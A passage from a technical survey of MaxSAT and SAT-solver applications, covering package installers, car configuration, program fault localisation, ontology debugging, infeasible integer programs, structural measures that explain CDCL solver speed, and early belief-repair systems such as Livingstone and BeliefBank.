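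The solver also has no weights. According to Klode's *observations in debsat* (2024), users can only require or reject packages and choose the order in which the search makes and undoes its decisions. A later version, described in Debian's *accepted apt 3.1.1 source into experimental* (2025), orders the manually installed packages by preference and keeps them unless it has to give one up. This is closer to the linear search for an MCS than to MaxSAT, and it shares that search's weakness, since it may give up many low-ranked packages to keep one ranked higher.

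Conda, which manages scientific software, changed its default solver but still uses SAT. Its original solver calls a SAT solver repeatedly as it improves a plan. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) reports 154 calls for two environments, involving 151 different formulas, 46 of them unsatisfiable. The original solver was notoriously slow, and in 2023 Conda made a faster one the default. The replacement builds on libsolv, the SAT-based library behind openSUSE's package manager.

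### Configuring cars and other products

A car manufacturer's rules state which engines, gearboxes, trims and options go together, often separately for each country. The rules are hard constraints and the customer's choices are soft ones, so an MCS is a minimal set of choices to change. Rouven Walter, Christoph Zengler and Wolfgang Küchlin applied MaxSAT to car orders in 2013, using data from BMW. They also treated the reverse case, in which the order is fixed and the manufacturer wants to know which of its rules block the order. The same formula then gives a different repair because different clauses are soft.

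Customers who configure a car online expect an answer after every click. A manufacturer can do most of the computation in advance, since the rules change much less often than the choices. In 2002 Jérôme Amilhastre, Hélène Fargier and Pierre Marquis compiled a set of rules into a diagram in which each path represents a valid product. Finding the minimum-weight change to an impossible set of choices then takes time proportional to the size of the diagram. The diagram can be exponentially large in the worst case, but it was manageable for a Renault model with about 100 variables and more than a trillion valid configurations.

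### Locating faults in circuits and programs

Reiter's full adder had one observation, but when several tests fail, a diagnosis must explain all of them. Combining separate diagnoses for each test works badly. Orvalho and colleagues illustrate this with a short C program that should print the largest of three numbers but has errors in all three conditions. One older tool ranks the diagnoses by how many tests they explain and reports two lines that contain none of the errors. Another combines the diagnoses for the three tests in every possible way and produces 1,297 candidates, only one of them correct.

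The tool CFaults copies the program once for each failing test. Each copy has its own values, but all copies share the variables that mark statements as healthy or faulty, so switching off a statement in one copy switches it off in all of them. The rest is the usual MaxSAT form of diagnosis, with statements as the components. RC2 finds a minimum-weight set of statements to treat as faulty, and the programmer still has to write the correction.

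If every statement has the same weight, the solver may identify the line that reads the input as faulty, because switching it off allows the input to take any value that gives the right output. Orvalho and colleagues therefore give input and output statements much higher weights.

In the experiments, CFaults and several competitors ran with 32 GB of memory and a limit of one hour per program or half an hour per circuit. HSD, the strongest competitor, uses an implicit hitting set loop and checks each test separately.

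| Test set | Faulty instances | CFaults | HSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS, an industrial C program of about 180 lines | 41 | 41 (100%) | 41 (100%) |
| Student programs in C | 682 | 480 (70%) | 375 (55%) |
| ISCAS85 circuits | 12,147 | 8,969 (74%) | 9,735 (80%) |

CFaults ran out of time on 28% of the student programs, even though they came from a first programming course. The set originally contained 1,431 programs, but ordinary static checkers had already found a problem, such as an uninitialised variable, in 749 of them. In practice, quick heuristic checks therefore handled more programs than MaxSAT did. The encoding must also unroll loops up to a chosen number of iterations, so it can miss faults that appear only after more iterations.

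Using more failing tests makes a diagnosis more reliable but harder to compute. On the circuits, raising the number of failing tests from ten to fifty lowered the success rate of CFaults from 82% to 69% and that of HSD from 87% to 76%.

On C programs, shrinking the cores cut the average number that HSD needed from 105 to 7, but the shrinking took about 98% of the running time, and HSD finished four fewer programs than it did without shrinking. The benefit of minimal cores therefore depends on how long each SAT call takes.

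In 2024, CFaults also gave students in a first-year course hints about where their errors were, and 69% of those surveyed found the hints helpful.

### Debugging medical ontologies

An ontology is a set of formal statements about how terms relate. SNOMED CT, a terminology for health records, defines more than 350,000 medical concepts. Its errors usually show up as false conclusions rather than contradictions. In the best-known example, which Franz Baader and Boontawee Suntisrivaraporn analysed in 2008, SNOMED CT classified amputating a finger as amputating a hand.

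To find the cause, a program adds a hard clause saying that this conclusion is false, which contradicts the ontology. Each statement in the ontology is a soft clause, and other hard clauses describe how new conclusions follow from old ones. A MUS is a minimal set of statements that implies the error, and an MCS is a minimal set whose removal prevents it. Roberto Sebastiani and Michele Vescovi showed in 2009 that for the simple logic behind SNOMED CT, all these clauses are Horn clauses. A program can therefore test a set of them for consistency in linear time, even though the formulas are enormous. Later programs combined this fast test with a search like MARCO's to list all the explanations.

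Deleting a statement was a poor remedy for the finger example because the statements behind the false conclusion also supported many correct ones. The error came from the ontology's workaround for expressing that one body part belongs to another. Suntisrivaraporn, Baader and colleagues had proposed replacing this workaround throughout with a proper part-whole relation. The solver could identify the statements that produced the error, but people who understood the subject had to work out that the modelling needed to change.

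### Infeasible linear and integer programs

Companies plan production, staffing and transport with linear programs, and with integer programs if some quantities must be whole numbers. If the requirements contradict one another, the standard diagnostic is an irreducible infeasible subsystem, which is a MUS of inequalities. Commercial solvers have a built-in function to find one, often by the deletion method.

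Numerical limits can also be relaxed by degrees, for example by raising a budget from 100 to 103, whereas a clause either holds or fails. If the model has no whole-number requirements, minimising the total excess over all limits is a linear program and therefore easy to solve. If a planner must instead choose which limits to drop, finding the fewest is NP-hard, even without whole-number requirements.

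A MUS found by deletion may be much larger than the smallest one, which makes it harder for people to read. In *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, Fischetti (2026) searched for the smallest MUS by collecting correction sets and looking for the smallest set that hits them all. This uses the duality in the opposite direction from MaxSAT. Constraints, variable bounds and whole-number requirements could all be dropped, and each counted equally.

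Fischetti tested 30 integer programs with at most 1,000 such elements, allowing 20 minutes of search for each. On 15 of them, the lower and upper bounds met in all five runs with the commercial solver Gurobi. For one of these, p0201inf, which has 335 elements, the search found a conflict of nine elements in about a second. For stein45inf, which has 377, the typical run ended with a lower bound of 22 and a conflict of 241.

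For most users, the sensible choice is the usual heuristic, a solver's built-in function followed by deletion. It took a median of 9 seconds, though on different hardware. It also found nine elements for p0201inf, and 211 for stein45inf, fewer than the long search found. On other instances it did much worse, with 253 elements instead of 67 in one case. Fischetti also cites a 2025 study of auctions and scheduling in which the smallest conflict was more than two constraints shorter than the built-in function's answer in only 7% of cases, but took about 10,000 times as long to find.

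Rounding can also create spurious small conflicts. One model in the test set requires whole numbers x, y and z to satisfy 0.9x + y = z, as 60, 3 and 57 do. A computer cannot store 0.9 exactly in binary, and no permitted whole numbers satisfy the equation exactly with the stored value. In exact arithmetic, the smallest conflict therefore has four elements and is of no use to the modeller. With a tiny tolerance, the smallest conflict has 23 elements.

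### What the successful cases share

The settings where these methods work well tend to share four features: the constraints are explicit, engineers wrote them, the system was consistent before a recent change, and someone has decided which constraints may be given up. It is hard to say how much each feature contributes, because almost no experiment varies one while keeping the others fixed, and tools that failed early left few records.

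The first feature is present in every case because a solver cannot start without it, but it does not guarantee that the constraints are right. OPIUM and apt-get both failed on 35 installation attempts. Tucker and colleagues attribute these failures to errors in the distribution, such as a dependency on a package that did not exist. A missing rule is worse, because the solver then returns a plan that satisfies every recorded constraint but still breaks the machine.

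Engineers or other specialists wrote the package rules, the car rules, the circuits and SNOMED CT, while beginners wrote the student programs. The best tool failed on 30% of the student programs and on none of the TCAS versions. That fits the idea that professional authorship helps, but the comparison is weak because the TCAS versions are all variants of one program, and the researchers made some of its statements hard constraints, knowing they were never faulty.

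The evidence for prior consistency is strongest in software installation. In the OPIUM data, 84% of attempts required no removals, so most of the tool's successes were additions to a working system, not repairs. The faults in TCAS and the ISCAS85 circuits were also deliberate changes to working designs, whereas many of the student programs had probably never worked. Even when a constraint set was once consistent, its smallest conflict can be hard to find. Judging by its name, stein45inf is a well-known feasible test problem that someone altered to make it infeasible, yet the size of its smallest conflict is known only to be between 22 and 211 elements.

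Specifying which constraints may be dropped improves the answer in nearly every application. Without such a rule, the fault finder reports the input line as the fault, and an installer may remove the kernel. The rule can also make the search easier. In something close to a controlled test, Fischetti ran a standard implicit hitting set loop on the same models under two rules. The loop found a provably smallest conflict in almost all runs when only the main constraints could be dropped, but in very few when bounds and whole-number requirements could be dropped as well.

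## Why do structured industrial instances yield to solvers, and which do not?

The usual explanation for the success of CDCL solvers is that industrial formulas have some structure that random ones lack. Researchers have tried for more than 20 years to identify it. In *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical SAT Formulas*, Li, Chung and colleagues argue that a measure of this structure should separate formulas that are easy for solvers from those that are hard, and that a good value should guarantee a short solving time. They knew of no earlier measure that did both for a large share of industrial instances.

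Many of the measures start from a graph with one point for each variable and a link between any two variables that share a clause. In the running example, C2 links x to y and C4 links x to z.

### Treewidth, backdoors and backbones

Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. The graph of the running example is a tree, so its treewidth is 1. If every pair of a graph's n points is linked, the treewidth is n − 1. A program can solve a formula of low treewidth by working through the graph piece by piece and keeping a table of the possible values of the variables where two pieces meet. The program's running time is exponential in the treewidth but linear in the size of the formula.

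CDCL solvers do not work this way. Mateescu (2011) points out in *Treewidth in Industrial SAT Benchmarks* that their running times seem to be far from this bound, and Li and colleagues note that many industrial formulas are easy despite their large treewidth.

A backdoor is a set of variables whose values, once fixed, let unit propagation decide the rest of the formula without further guesses. A strong backdoor works for every assignment to its variables. With a strong backdoor of 20 variables, a solver needs at most about a million rounds of propagation, however large the formula is. A weak backdoor only has to work for one assignment, which must lead to a solution.

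Strong backdoors are hard to find. In *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*, Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017) thought it infeasible to get any useful upper bound on their size in the formulas they studied. They defined a broader kind of backdoor, which also lets the solver learn clauses and restart (drop its guesses but keep what it has learned). To estimate its size, they ran a solver and recorded which variables lay behind the learned clauses it ended up using.

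The backbone of a formula is the set of variables that have the same value in every satisfying assignment. Backbones and weak backdoors exist only for satisfiable formulas, so neither can explain why solvers are fast on the unsatisfiable calls that produce cores.

### A comparison on 7,000 formulas

Zulkoski and colleagues measured all of these on nearly 7,000 formulas from SAT competitions. About 1,200 came from varied applications, 800 were purpose-built, and 5,000 came from the "Agile" track, whose formulas all come from a single software-testing tool. They also included 126 random formulas that a solver could finish within five minutes. For each measure, they then calculated how much of the variation in solving time (on a logarithmic scale) it accounts for when combined with the numbers of variables and clauses.

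| Measure | Variation explained, applications | Variation explained, Agile | Average value, applications | Average value, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of variables and clauses only | 3% | 84% | | |
| Treewidth (share of variables) | 5% | 91% | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Weak backdoor (share of variables) | 4% | 54% | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Backdoor with learning and restarts (share of variables) | 14% | 87% | 0.35 | 0.64 |
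| Backbone (share of variables) | 18% | 39% | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Modularity and number of communities | 6% | 86% | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Best combination of five features | 29% | 93% | | |

On the application formulas, each measure alone accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. The rows are not strictly comparable, because each covers only the formulas for which the measurement finished (218 for backbones, 1,180 for treewidth). The Agile figures are much higher, but the numbers of variables and clauses already account for 84% of the variation there, which leaves little for structure to explain.

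The last two columns show that application formulas differ from random ones, but the values are not good enough to make the theoretical guarantees useful. A treewidth of 0.32 per variable means 3,200 for a formula with 10,000 variables, and a running-time bound exponential in 3,200 is too large to be useful. The treewidth values are upper bounds, so the true treewidth may be lower.

The backdoor estimates also depend on the solver. On 2,145 Agile formulas, Zulkoski and colleagues changed only how often the solver restarted. When it restarted after every conflict, it took 6.1 seconds on average and the backdoor contained 13% of the variables. Without restarts, it averaged 18.1 seconds and the backdoor contained 25%. The formulas were the same, so part of the link between backdoor size and solving time probably arises because a short run touches fewer variables.

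### Community structure

A graph has community structure if its points fall into groups with many links inside them and few between them. The standard measure is modularity, Q. For a given division into communities C, it is

$$Q = \sum_{C} \left[ \frac{\text{links inside } C}{\text{all links}} - \left( \frac{\text{link ends in } C}{\text{all link ends}} \right)^2 \right].$$

The squared term is the share of links that would fall inside C by chance. The modularity of a graph is the highest Q over all its possible divisions. It is close to 1 if the graph separates into many nearly independent groups.

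It seems plausible that this helps a solver, which could work on one community at a time. *Impact of Community Structure on SAT Solver Performance*, by Newsham, Ganesh and colleagues, supports the idea. In 189 industrial formulas, the learned clauses that solvers rate as most useful tended to involve few communities. On a mixed set of industrial, purpose-built and random formulas, modularity and the number of communities also predicted solving time better than the numbers of variables and clauses.

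Zulkoski and colleagues found a much weaker relationship, the 6% in the table. They simplified the formulas first and analysed each type separately. Pooling the types may account for much of the difference. Modularity separates industrial from random formulas very well, so if the two types also differ in difficulty, modularity will predict solving time in a mixed set even if it predicts nothing within either type.

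*On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) proves that high modularity does not make a formula easy. Combining 100 copies of any hard formula, each with its own variables, produces a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the original is, so it is no easier to solve. Yet treating each copy as a community gives the combined formula a modularity of at least 1 − 1/100 = 0.99. The paper extends this argument to several other measures of clustering.

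A formula made of copies is artificial, so they also studied a random model that other researchers had designed to resemble industrial formulas. It divides the variables into c communities. Each clause lies inside a single community with probability p and otherwise connects several. The expected modularity is at least p − 1/c, so 20 communities and p = 0.9 give at least 0.85, more than the average application formula has. Mull and colleagues proved that CDCL solvers nearly always need exponential time on unsatisfiable formulas from this model, provided that the number of communities grows more slowly than the tenth root of the number of variables. Their experiments suggest that this remains true with many more communities. (The result is about the length of the proofs that CDCL produces and assumes no unproved conjecture, so faster algorithms of other kinds do not affect it.)

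Communities can save much time without making the growth polynomial. If 1,000 variables fall into 20 groups of 50 with no links between them, exhaustive search has to try 20 × $2^{50}$ assignments instead of $2^{1000}$.

### Hierarchies of communities

Li and colleagues therefore kept dividing the communities into smaller ones until no further division raised the modularity. The idea is that engineers build systems from modules within modules, so the formulas have the same nested structure. They computed 49 features for 10,869 formulas and trained a statistical model to predict solving time. The model explained about 85% of the variation. The most informative features included the size of the smallest communities and the number of links between communities.

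This is the best fit of any measure so far, but it comes from only 1,880 formulas, because Li and colleagues excluded any that the solver finished almost instantly or could not finish in 5,000 seconds. The model therefore provides little evidence about what separates feasible formulas from infeasible ones. It also combined different types of formula. When they trained it on each type separately, it explained 94% of the variation for Agile formulas, 74% for verification and 48% for cryptography.

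Cryptographic formulas are the clearest example of structured formulas that solvers can't handle. The solver left 71% of them undecided, compared with 13% of the verification formulas. Many describe the circuit of a hash function such as SHA-256, and solving them means finding an input that produces a given output. The circuit is as structured as other hardware, but its designers intended this search to be infeasible. Li and colleagues could not identify the feature that makes these formulas hard for CDCL.

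Formulas with good enough values on the main features provably cannot contain a large expander, a sparse graph with no weakly connected parts. Most proofs that a formula is hard for CDCL rely on expanders, so this rules out the usual reason for hardness. The result doesn't give an upper bound on solving time. If only some of the features have good values, some formulas still require very long proofs.

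Other proposals have similar gaps. According to *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016), most industrial formulas are scale-free, meaning a few variables occur in very many clauses and most occur in few. But Li and colleagues cite a proof that some random formulas with very uneven numbers of occurrences are hard too. The survey *On the Structure of the Boolean Satisfiability Problem* (2022) concluded that the evidence for structural measures covered only some types of formula and had no theoretical proof.

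### Mergeable clauses

When a solver combines two clauses, the result is usually longer than either. Combining (a or b or p) with (d or e or not p) gives (a or b or d or e). But if the clauses share a literal, as (a or b or p) and (a or d or not p) do, the result is (a or b or d), which is the same length as the original clauses. Such a pair is called mergeable. Formulas with many mergeable pairs should let a solver learn short clauses, which rule out more assignments and propagate sooner.

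Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers raised the number of mergeable pairs in random formulas and kept most other properties fixed. Solvers then refuted the unsatisfiable formulas faster and learned shorter clauses. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the number of pairs deliberately. But the formulas were random, and Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, consider it unclear whether industrial formulas consistently have many mergeable pairs.

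### Proofdoors

In March 2026, Singh and colleagues proposed a measure based on how a solver could reason through a formula. A proofdoor splits an unsatisfiable formula into a sequence of chunks. The solver works through them in order, carrying forward only a summary of what it has derived so far.

The summary is an interpolant. If a formula consists of two parts A and B that contradict each other, an interpolant is a statement that follows from A, contradicts B, and contains only variables that occur in both. In the running example, let A contain C1 (install the program) and C2 (the program needs library y), and let B contain C3 (library y is banned). Only y occurs in both parts, and the interpolant is the clause (y). Once the solver has this clause, it can derive the contradiction with C3 without using C1 and C2 again.

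Hardware verification gives a more realistic example, where the question is often whether a circuit can reach a forbidden state in exactly K steps. The formula contains one copy of the circuit for each step, and each copy passes its state to the next. The steps are the natural chunks, and the interpolant after step 10 restricts the states the circuit can be in at that point. If the interpolants stay short, 100 steps should take roughly 100 times as much work as one.

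Singh and colleagues proved that a formula with a proofdoor has a refutation of size at most

$$O(n \cdot 3^{w+s} \cdot k \cdot c).$$

Here

- n is the number of variables in the formula;
- k is the number of chunks;
- c is the largest number of clauses in any interpolant;
- s is the largest number of clauses of one interpolant that the solver needs in order to derive any single clause of the next (the last interpolant may have at most s clauses in total);
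- w is the largest pathwidth of any chunk. Pathwidth resembles treewidth but measures how far a graph is from being a path. The graph in this case links each variable to the clauses that contain it.

The proof builds on an earlier result that an unsatisfiable formula of pathwidth w has a refutation of size about $n \cdot 3^w$. To derive one clause of an interpolant, it is enough to assume that the clause is false and refute the current chunk together with s clauses from the previous interpolant. Those s clauses raise the pathwidth by at most s, so the derivation has size at most about $n \cdot 3^{w+s}$. The bound follows because there are k chunks and at most c clauses per interpolant.

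Doubling n, k or c therefore doubles the bound, and adding one to w or s triples it. Singh and colleagues call a proofdoor small if k and c grow at most in proportion to n, and w and s at most in proportion to log n. The bound is then polynomial, but it may still be very large. With k = c = n and w + s = log₂ n, it is about $n^{4.6}$, or $10^{18}$ for 10,000 variables.

A short refutation is useful only if a solver can find it. Singh and colleagues also proved that CDCL can refute any formula with a small proofdoor in polynomial time, but their version of CDCL always picks the right variable and value, restarts after every conflict, and never deletes a learned clause. The theorem therefore shows that a fast run exists, but a real solver picks variables and values using heuristics and may miss it. Finding a short proof of this kind is NP-hard in general, even when one exists.

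### Good and bad ways to cut a formula

As an application, Singh and colleagues considered formulas for verifying that floating-point addition gives the same result for a + b and b + a. Each formula encodes two adder circuits with their inputs swapped and requires some output bit to differ. The chunks follow the stages of the adder (comparing exponents, shifting, adding, rounding), with each stage cut into small slices. Each interpolant consists mainly of equalities between corresponding wires in the two circuits. Both w and s stay constant as the number of bits grows, although the whole formula has a large pathwidth. The proof covers a simplified adder for positive numbers.

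A bad choice of chunks can make the summaries exponentially large. Suppose a formula contains two multipliers, and a cut puts one complete multiplier on one side and everything else on the other. The summary must then capture the whole relation between that multiplier's inputs and its output. Singh and colleagues proved that for n-bit numbers this takes at least $2^n$ clauses if the multiplier comes last, and exponentially many if it comes first. But the same formula has a small proofdoor if each chunk covers the same few columns of both multipliers.

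They also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every computable family of unsatisfiable formulas, whether the family has refutations of polynomial size. So no computable measure can separate all the easy families from all the hard ones.

### A scaling study of 766 circuits

*Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports how solving time grows as a formula gets larger. The researchers took 766 circuits from a hardware verification competition and generated a formula from each circuit for every number of steps K from 1 to 100, 76,600 in all. They ran the solver CaDiCaL on each circuit's formulas until it timed out or reached a satisfiable formula. To isolate the effect of CDCL, they switched off simplification and the deletion of learned clauses.

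For each family, they fitted a linear, a polynomial and an exponential curve to the solving times and chose the best fit, with a small bonus for the linear one. They then repeated the experiment with a solver that does not learn clauses.

| Growth of solving time | Families, with clause learning | Families, without clause learning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 333 (43%) | 169 (22%) |
| Polynomial, faster than linear | 268 (35%) | 272 (36%) |
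| Exponential | 148 (19%) | 236 (31%) |
| Unclassified | 17 (2%) | 89 (12%) |

Almost a fifth of these real circuits showed exponential growth, even though hardware verification is one of the great successes of SAT solving. Clause learning roughly doubled the number of linear families, but 169 were already linear without it. When the solver was again allowed to delete learned clauses, 730 of the 766 labels stayed the same.

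The labels describe only the range that Zhang and colleagues tested. A family that looks linear up to 100 steps could grow faster later, and a curve fitted to a handful of points can be misleading. (The unclassified families had fewer than five.)

The linear and exponential families come from the same collection and the same tool, which makes them a good test of the older measures. Zhang and colleagues tried three of these measures, and none separated the two families. Both families had similar ratios of clauses to variables and high modularity.

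Treewidth failed for a different reason. In a formula with one copy of the circuit per step, the treewidth depends on the circuit and does not keep growing with the number of steps. An algorithm that exploited treewidth would therefore scale linearly on every family, but CDCL does not. The constant factor could still be enormous for a large circuit, and Singh and colleagues cite formulas of this type as examples of large width. Zhang and colleagues did not test backdoors, backbones or mergeable clauses because they thought earlier work had already ruled them out.

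### Did the solver find small proofdoors?

Zhang and colleagues then used the steps as chunks and computed interpolants between them. As K grew, the number of clauses in each interpolant stayed below a constant in many linear families but grew exponentially in most of the exponential families.

They also tested whether the solver reasons in this order. A set of clauses absorbs a clause if adding it would not let unit propagation derive anything new. The researchers cut the solver's proof into stages and checked whether the clauses learned by each stage absorbed the corresponding interpolant. They did this for the strongest interpolants, which contain everything a part implies about the shared variables, and for interpolants extracted from a proof by Kenneth McMillan's standard method.

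| Interpolants | Type of family | Families | All absorbed in order | Not all absorbed in order | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | linear | 60 | 41 | 7 | 12 |
| Strongest | exponential | 28 | 3 | 1 | 24 |
| McMillan | linear | 242 | 102 | 31 | 109 |
| McMillan | exponential | 71 | 7 | 11 | 53 |

With the McMillan interpolants, the solver absorbed everything in order in 77% of the linear families and 39% of the exponential families where the check finished. With the strongest interpolants, the figures are 85% and 75%, but the 75% is three families out of four. Absorption alone is therefore weak evidence for proofdoors, and the case for them depends more on the sizes of the interpolants.

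The size data are also incomplete, because Zhang and colleagues could compute the strongest interpolants for less than a fifth of the families of either type. They might also have missed a small proofdoor in an exponential family, since each cut allows a huge number of interpolants and they computed at most three. Even with c, w and s constant, the theorem's bound grows with the square of K, because n and k both grow with K, so the bound is consistent with linear growth but doesn't predict it.

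Solving time for one circuit, 6s54, grows exponentially when the number of steps is odd and linearly when it is even, and the size of the proofdoor follows the same pattern. The circuit and the encoding are identical in both cases, so differences between circuits can't explain the pattern. Zhang and colleagues do not know why it happens.

### Scrambling

In their last experiment, Zhang and colleagues took linear families and shuffled the order of the clauses and of the literals within each clause. They also swapped true and false for about 1% of the variables. These changes don't make the problem harder in theory, since any solution to the scrambled formula can be translated back into a solution to the original. Yet solving time rose by 738% on average.

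McMillan interpolants could be computed at three or more depths for 184 of the scrambled families. The size of the proofdoor still grew linearly in 28% of these and exponentially in another 28%. The remaining 45% fitted neither pattern well.

Scrambling a formula doesn't change its treewidth, modularity, backbone or smallest backdoor size, and a formula with a small proofdoor still has one afterwards, so none of these can explain the slowdown. Scrambling does change which variables the solver tries first. An engineer's tool writes a formula out step by step, and the order of the variables affects whether the solver works through those steps in a helpful order. The solver seems to benefit from the original layout even though it isn't given the steps explicitly.

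The average could hide large differences between families, and the experiment covers only hardware formulas with a natural order in time. It is an open question how much scrambling would slow a solver on, say, package dependencies, which have no such order.

### Random and industrial MaxSAT

A MaxSAT solver makes many SAT calls, and all of this applies to each one. But the whole problem can still be hard when each call is easy, as the earlier example of choosing a team showed.

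*Solving MaxSAT by Successive Calls to a SAT Solver* (El Halaby, 2016) compared solvers from 2013 and 2014 on weighted instances, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Of the four solvers shown in the table, WMiFuMax and MSUnCore are core-guided, QWMaxSAT uses solution-improving search, and MaxSatz2013f is a branch-and-bound solver without clause learning.

| Instances | Number | WMiFuMax | MSUnCore | QWMaxSAT | MaxSatz2013f |
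|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 119 |
| Industrial, all | 396 | 254 | 242 | 101 | 38 |
| – software upgrades | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| – software upgrades, PackUp tool | 99 | 46 | 0 | 17 | 25 |
| – genetics of family trees | 100 | 85 | 89 | 20 | 0 |
| – satellite photo schedules | 42 | 12 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| – planning with preferences | 29 | 11 | 25 | 29 | 5 |
| – timetables | 26 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

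Industrial instances differ sharply from random ones, but industrial families differ from one another almost as much. MSUnCore finished all 100 instances in one family of software upgrades and none of the 99 in the other. Neither core-guided solver finished a single timetable. The label "industrial" is therefore a poor guide to how solvers will perform on a new family.

*Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026) compares a new solver, CoreForge, with two strong solvers on 417 instances from the 2024 evaluation. CoreForge did worse overall, but a few instance families accounted for much of the gap.

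### What makes a MaxSAT instance easy?

The way the algorithms work suggests that four features make an instance easier to solve: small cores, little overlap between cores, a low optimal cost and simple weights. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

*On Using Unsatisfiability for Solving Maximum Satisfiability* (2007) compares early core-guided solvers on industrial instances and attributes a large difference in performance to the size of the cores. Large cores slow the solver down partly because Fu and Malik's algorithm adds an "exactly one" constraint for each core. If the solver writes this constraint as a ban on every pair, a core of 1,000 clauses needs about 500,000 extra clauses. Later encodings are far more compact, so this effect is probably weaker now than it was in 2007.

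Cores that share no clauses are easier for a solver, because each one adds its full weight to the lower bound and can be treated separately. When cores overlap heavily, there can be a huge number of them, as in the earlier example where at least ten of 20 soft clauses had to fail. Direct measurements of overlap in industrial instances are hard to find. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* mentions that researchers have divided MaxSAT instances by community to find smaller unsatisfiable parts. This method could work only if many conflicts lie within a community, so its use is an indirect sign of limited overlap.

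A **low optimal cost** limits how many cores a core-guided solver has to find. With equal weights, each core raises the lower bound by at least one, so the solver needs at most ten cores to reach an optimum of ten. Industrial repairs tend to be small, and those that FLINT found averaged five clauses. But a low cost doesn't limit the time needed to find each core. The formula with a single soft clause in the section on complexity has an optimal cost of at most 1, and it can be as hard to solve as any SAT problem.

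The weights of the soft clauses can make an instance hard for solvers that use a decision diagram to translate a weight limit into clauses. The diagram stays small if all the weights are equal or, as El Halaby points out, if they are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. But if each of n weights is the sum of the same large number and a different power of two, the diagram needs at least $2^{n/2}$ nodes, about a billion for 60 soft clauses.

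The number of distinct weights is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Difficulty for this encoding depends on how many different amounts of the limit can remain as the solver goes through the soft clauses. Both equal weights and a strict ranking keep that number low. The worst case can be weights that are nearly equal but all slightly different, as they might be if a person scored each constraint separately.

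## What has happened when AI systems repaired their own beliefs and memories?

Programs that repair their own beliefs are older than modern SAT solvers. The early ones sometimes had to store more conflicts than they could handle. Systems built on language models since 2021 mostly solve small formulas within milliseconds, but the constraints they start from are often wrong or missing.

### Truth maintenance and Livingstone

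In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores the reasons for each of its beliefs so that it can withdraw a belief when the reasons fail. It holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version, the ATMS (1986), tracks all the consistent sets at once. For every statement it stores a label, which lists the minimal consistent sets of assumptions from which the statement follows. It also stores the minimal inconsistent sets of assumptions, which are MUSes and which de Kleer called nogoods.

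If the assumptions are the five clauses of the running example, the label of "library y is on the machine" contains only the set {C1, C2}. The nogoods are {C1, C2, C3} and {C1, C4, C5}. To determine whether that statement follows from another selection of assumptions, the program only has to check whether the selection contains C1 and C2 but neither nogood.

These lookups are fast, but the labels can become exponentially long. In the earlier parcel problem, an ATMS would have to store about 3.5 billion nogoods. Later versions therefore computed labels only for the sets of assumptions that mattered to the current problem.

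Livingstone, a NASA program by Brian Williams and Pandurang Nayak, avoided the full list from the start. Its model gave each spacecraft component a few modes, such as "on", "off" and "stuck", with clauses for how the component behaves in each. A 1996 version for a simulated spacecraft had 80 components and about 11,000 clauses. When sensor readings contradicted the assumed modes, Livingstone searched for the most probable modes that fitted the readings and used each conflict it found to skip other candidates. A second search then looked for the commands that would use the fewest resources to restore the function the mission needed.

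In May 1999, Livingstone ran on the spacecraft Deep Space One as part of an experiment called the Remote Agent, and engineers simulated several faults. The Remote Agent revived an electronics unit that seemed to have failed, ignored a sensor that gave false readings, and switched to a control mode that didn't need a stuck thruster. There was one real failure, a deadlock in the Remote Agent's plan-execution software, and people on the ground had to diagnose it. Livingstone's model covered the spacecraft's hardware but not the agent's code.

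### Turning a language model's answers into clauses

Engineers wrote Livingstone's model by hand. A language model has no such list of beliefs, so the systems of 2021 to 2023 had to build one by asking the language model whether statements were true. They counted a statement as a belief if the answer was "yes".

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) repaired the beliefs of Macaw, a question-answering model, about 12,525 simple statements on 85 animals and plants. Before the repair, Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. As constraints, the researchers used 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". They took these from public databases of everyday facts and word meanings, and filtered the implications by hand.

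The encoding takes five steps.

1. Each statement becomes a variable.
2. Each of the model's answers becomes a soft clause with one literal. Its weight is the model's confidence in the answer, multiplied by a scaling factor.
3. Each rule becomes a soft clause too. "If a pine is a tree, it is a plant" becomes (not tree or plant).
4. A MaxSAT solver finds the cheapest repair.
5. If the repair gives up one of the model's answers, the system changes that answer in its memory. The model itself stays the same.

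Macaw actually believed that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose we assign made-up weights of 0.9 to "plant", 0.9 to "tree", 0.6 to "vertebrate", and 1.0 to each of two rules: trees are plants, and no plant is a vertebrate. This conflict has four minimal repairs.

| Clauses given up | Total weight |
|---|---|
| "a pine is a vertebrate" | 0.6 |
| the rule that no plant is a vertebrate | 1.0 |
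| "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a tree" | 1.8 |
| "a pine is a plant" and the rule that trees are plants | 1.9 |

The repair with the lowest penalty is correct, and BeliefBank did reject "a pine is a vertebrate". The belief that a pine is a plant was harder to reject because the belief about trees supported it.

The same arithmetic also led the system to conclude that a rat is a cat. Macaw had correctly denied this, but rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules implied that something with such properties is a cat. Together, these rules outweighed Macaw's answer and a strong rule supporting it. MaxSAT adds up the weights of failed clauses as if each were separate evidence, so ten rules that reflect the same resemblance between rats and cats count ten times.

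### Where the constraints came from

The next three systems replaced the handwritten rules with constraints that language models produced.

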